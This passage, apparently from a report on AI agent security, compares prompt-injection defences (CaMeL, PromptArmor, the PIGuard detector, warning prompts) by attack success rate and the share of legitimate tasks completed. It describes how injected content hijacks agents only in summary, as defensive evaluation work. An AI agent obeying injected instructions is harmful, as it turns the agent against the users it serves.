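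CaMeL separates the planning of actions from the processing of untrusted data and applies rules to each tool call. It had the lowest attack success rate, but attacks succeeded once against CaMeL and three times against PromptArmor, a difference that could easily be chance. CaMeL also completed only 11 of 40 tasks, while PromptArmor completed 36, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. A low attack success rate is less impressive in an agent that completes few tasks, because the agent may fail at the attacker's task too. In the 2024 tests, attacks on the undefended Command R+ succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, but the model completed only a quarter of its tasks even without an attack.

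Detectors can interfere with legitimate tasks just as much. In the *AutoDojo* tests, a detector called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10 percent to zero. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 89.5 to 54.4 percent, and newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions has almost no downside, but when Ning and colleagues tried one against their most effective attacks, the success rate stayed above 70 percent for nearly all agents.

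Restricting agents' actions may not always reduce task completion as much as CaMeL did in these 40 cases. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for groups of agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded against it on one benchmark, and on another it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than safeguards applied to each agent separately. That comparison doesn't count tasks lost to the separate safeguards, so the total loss could be larger.
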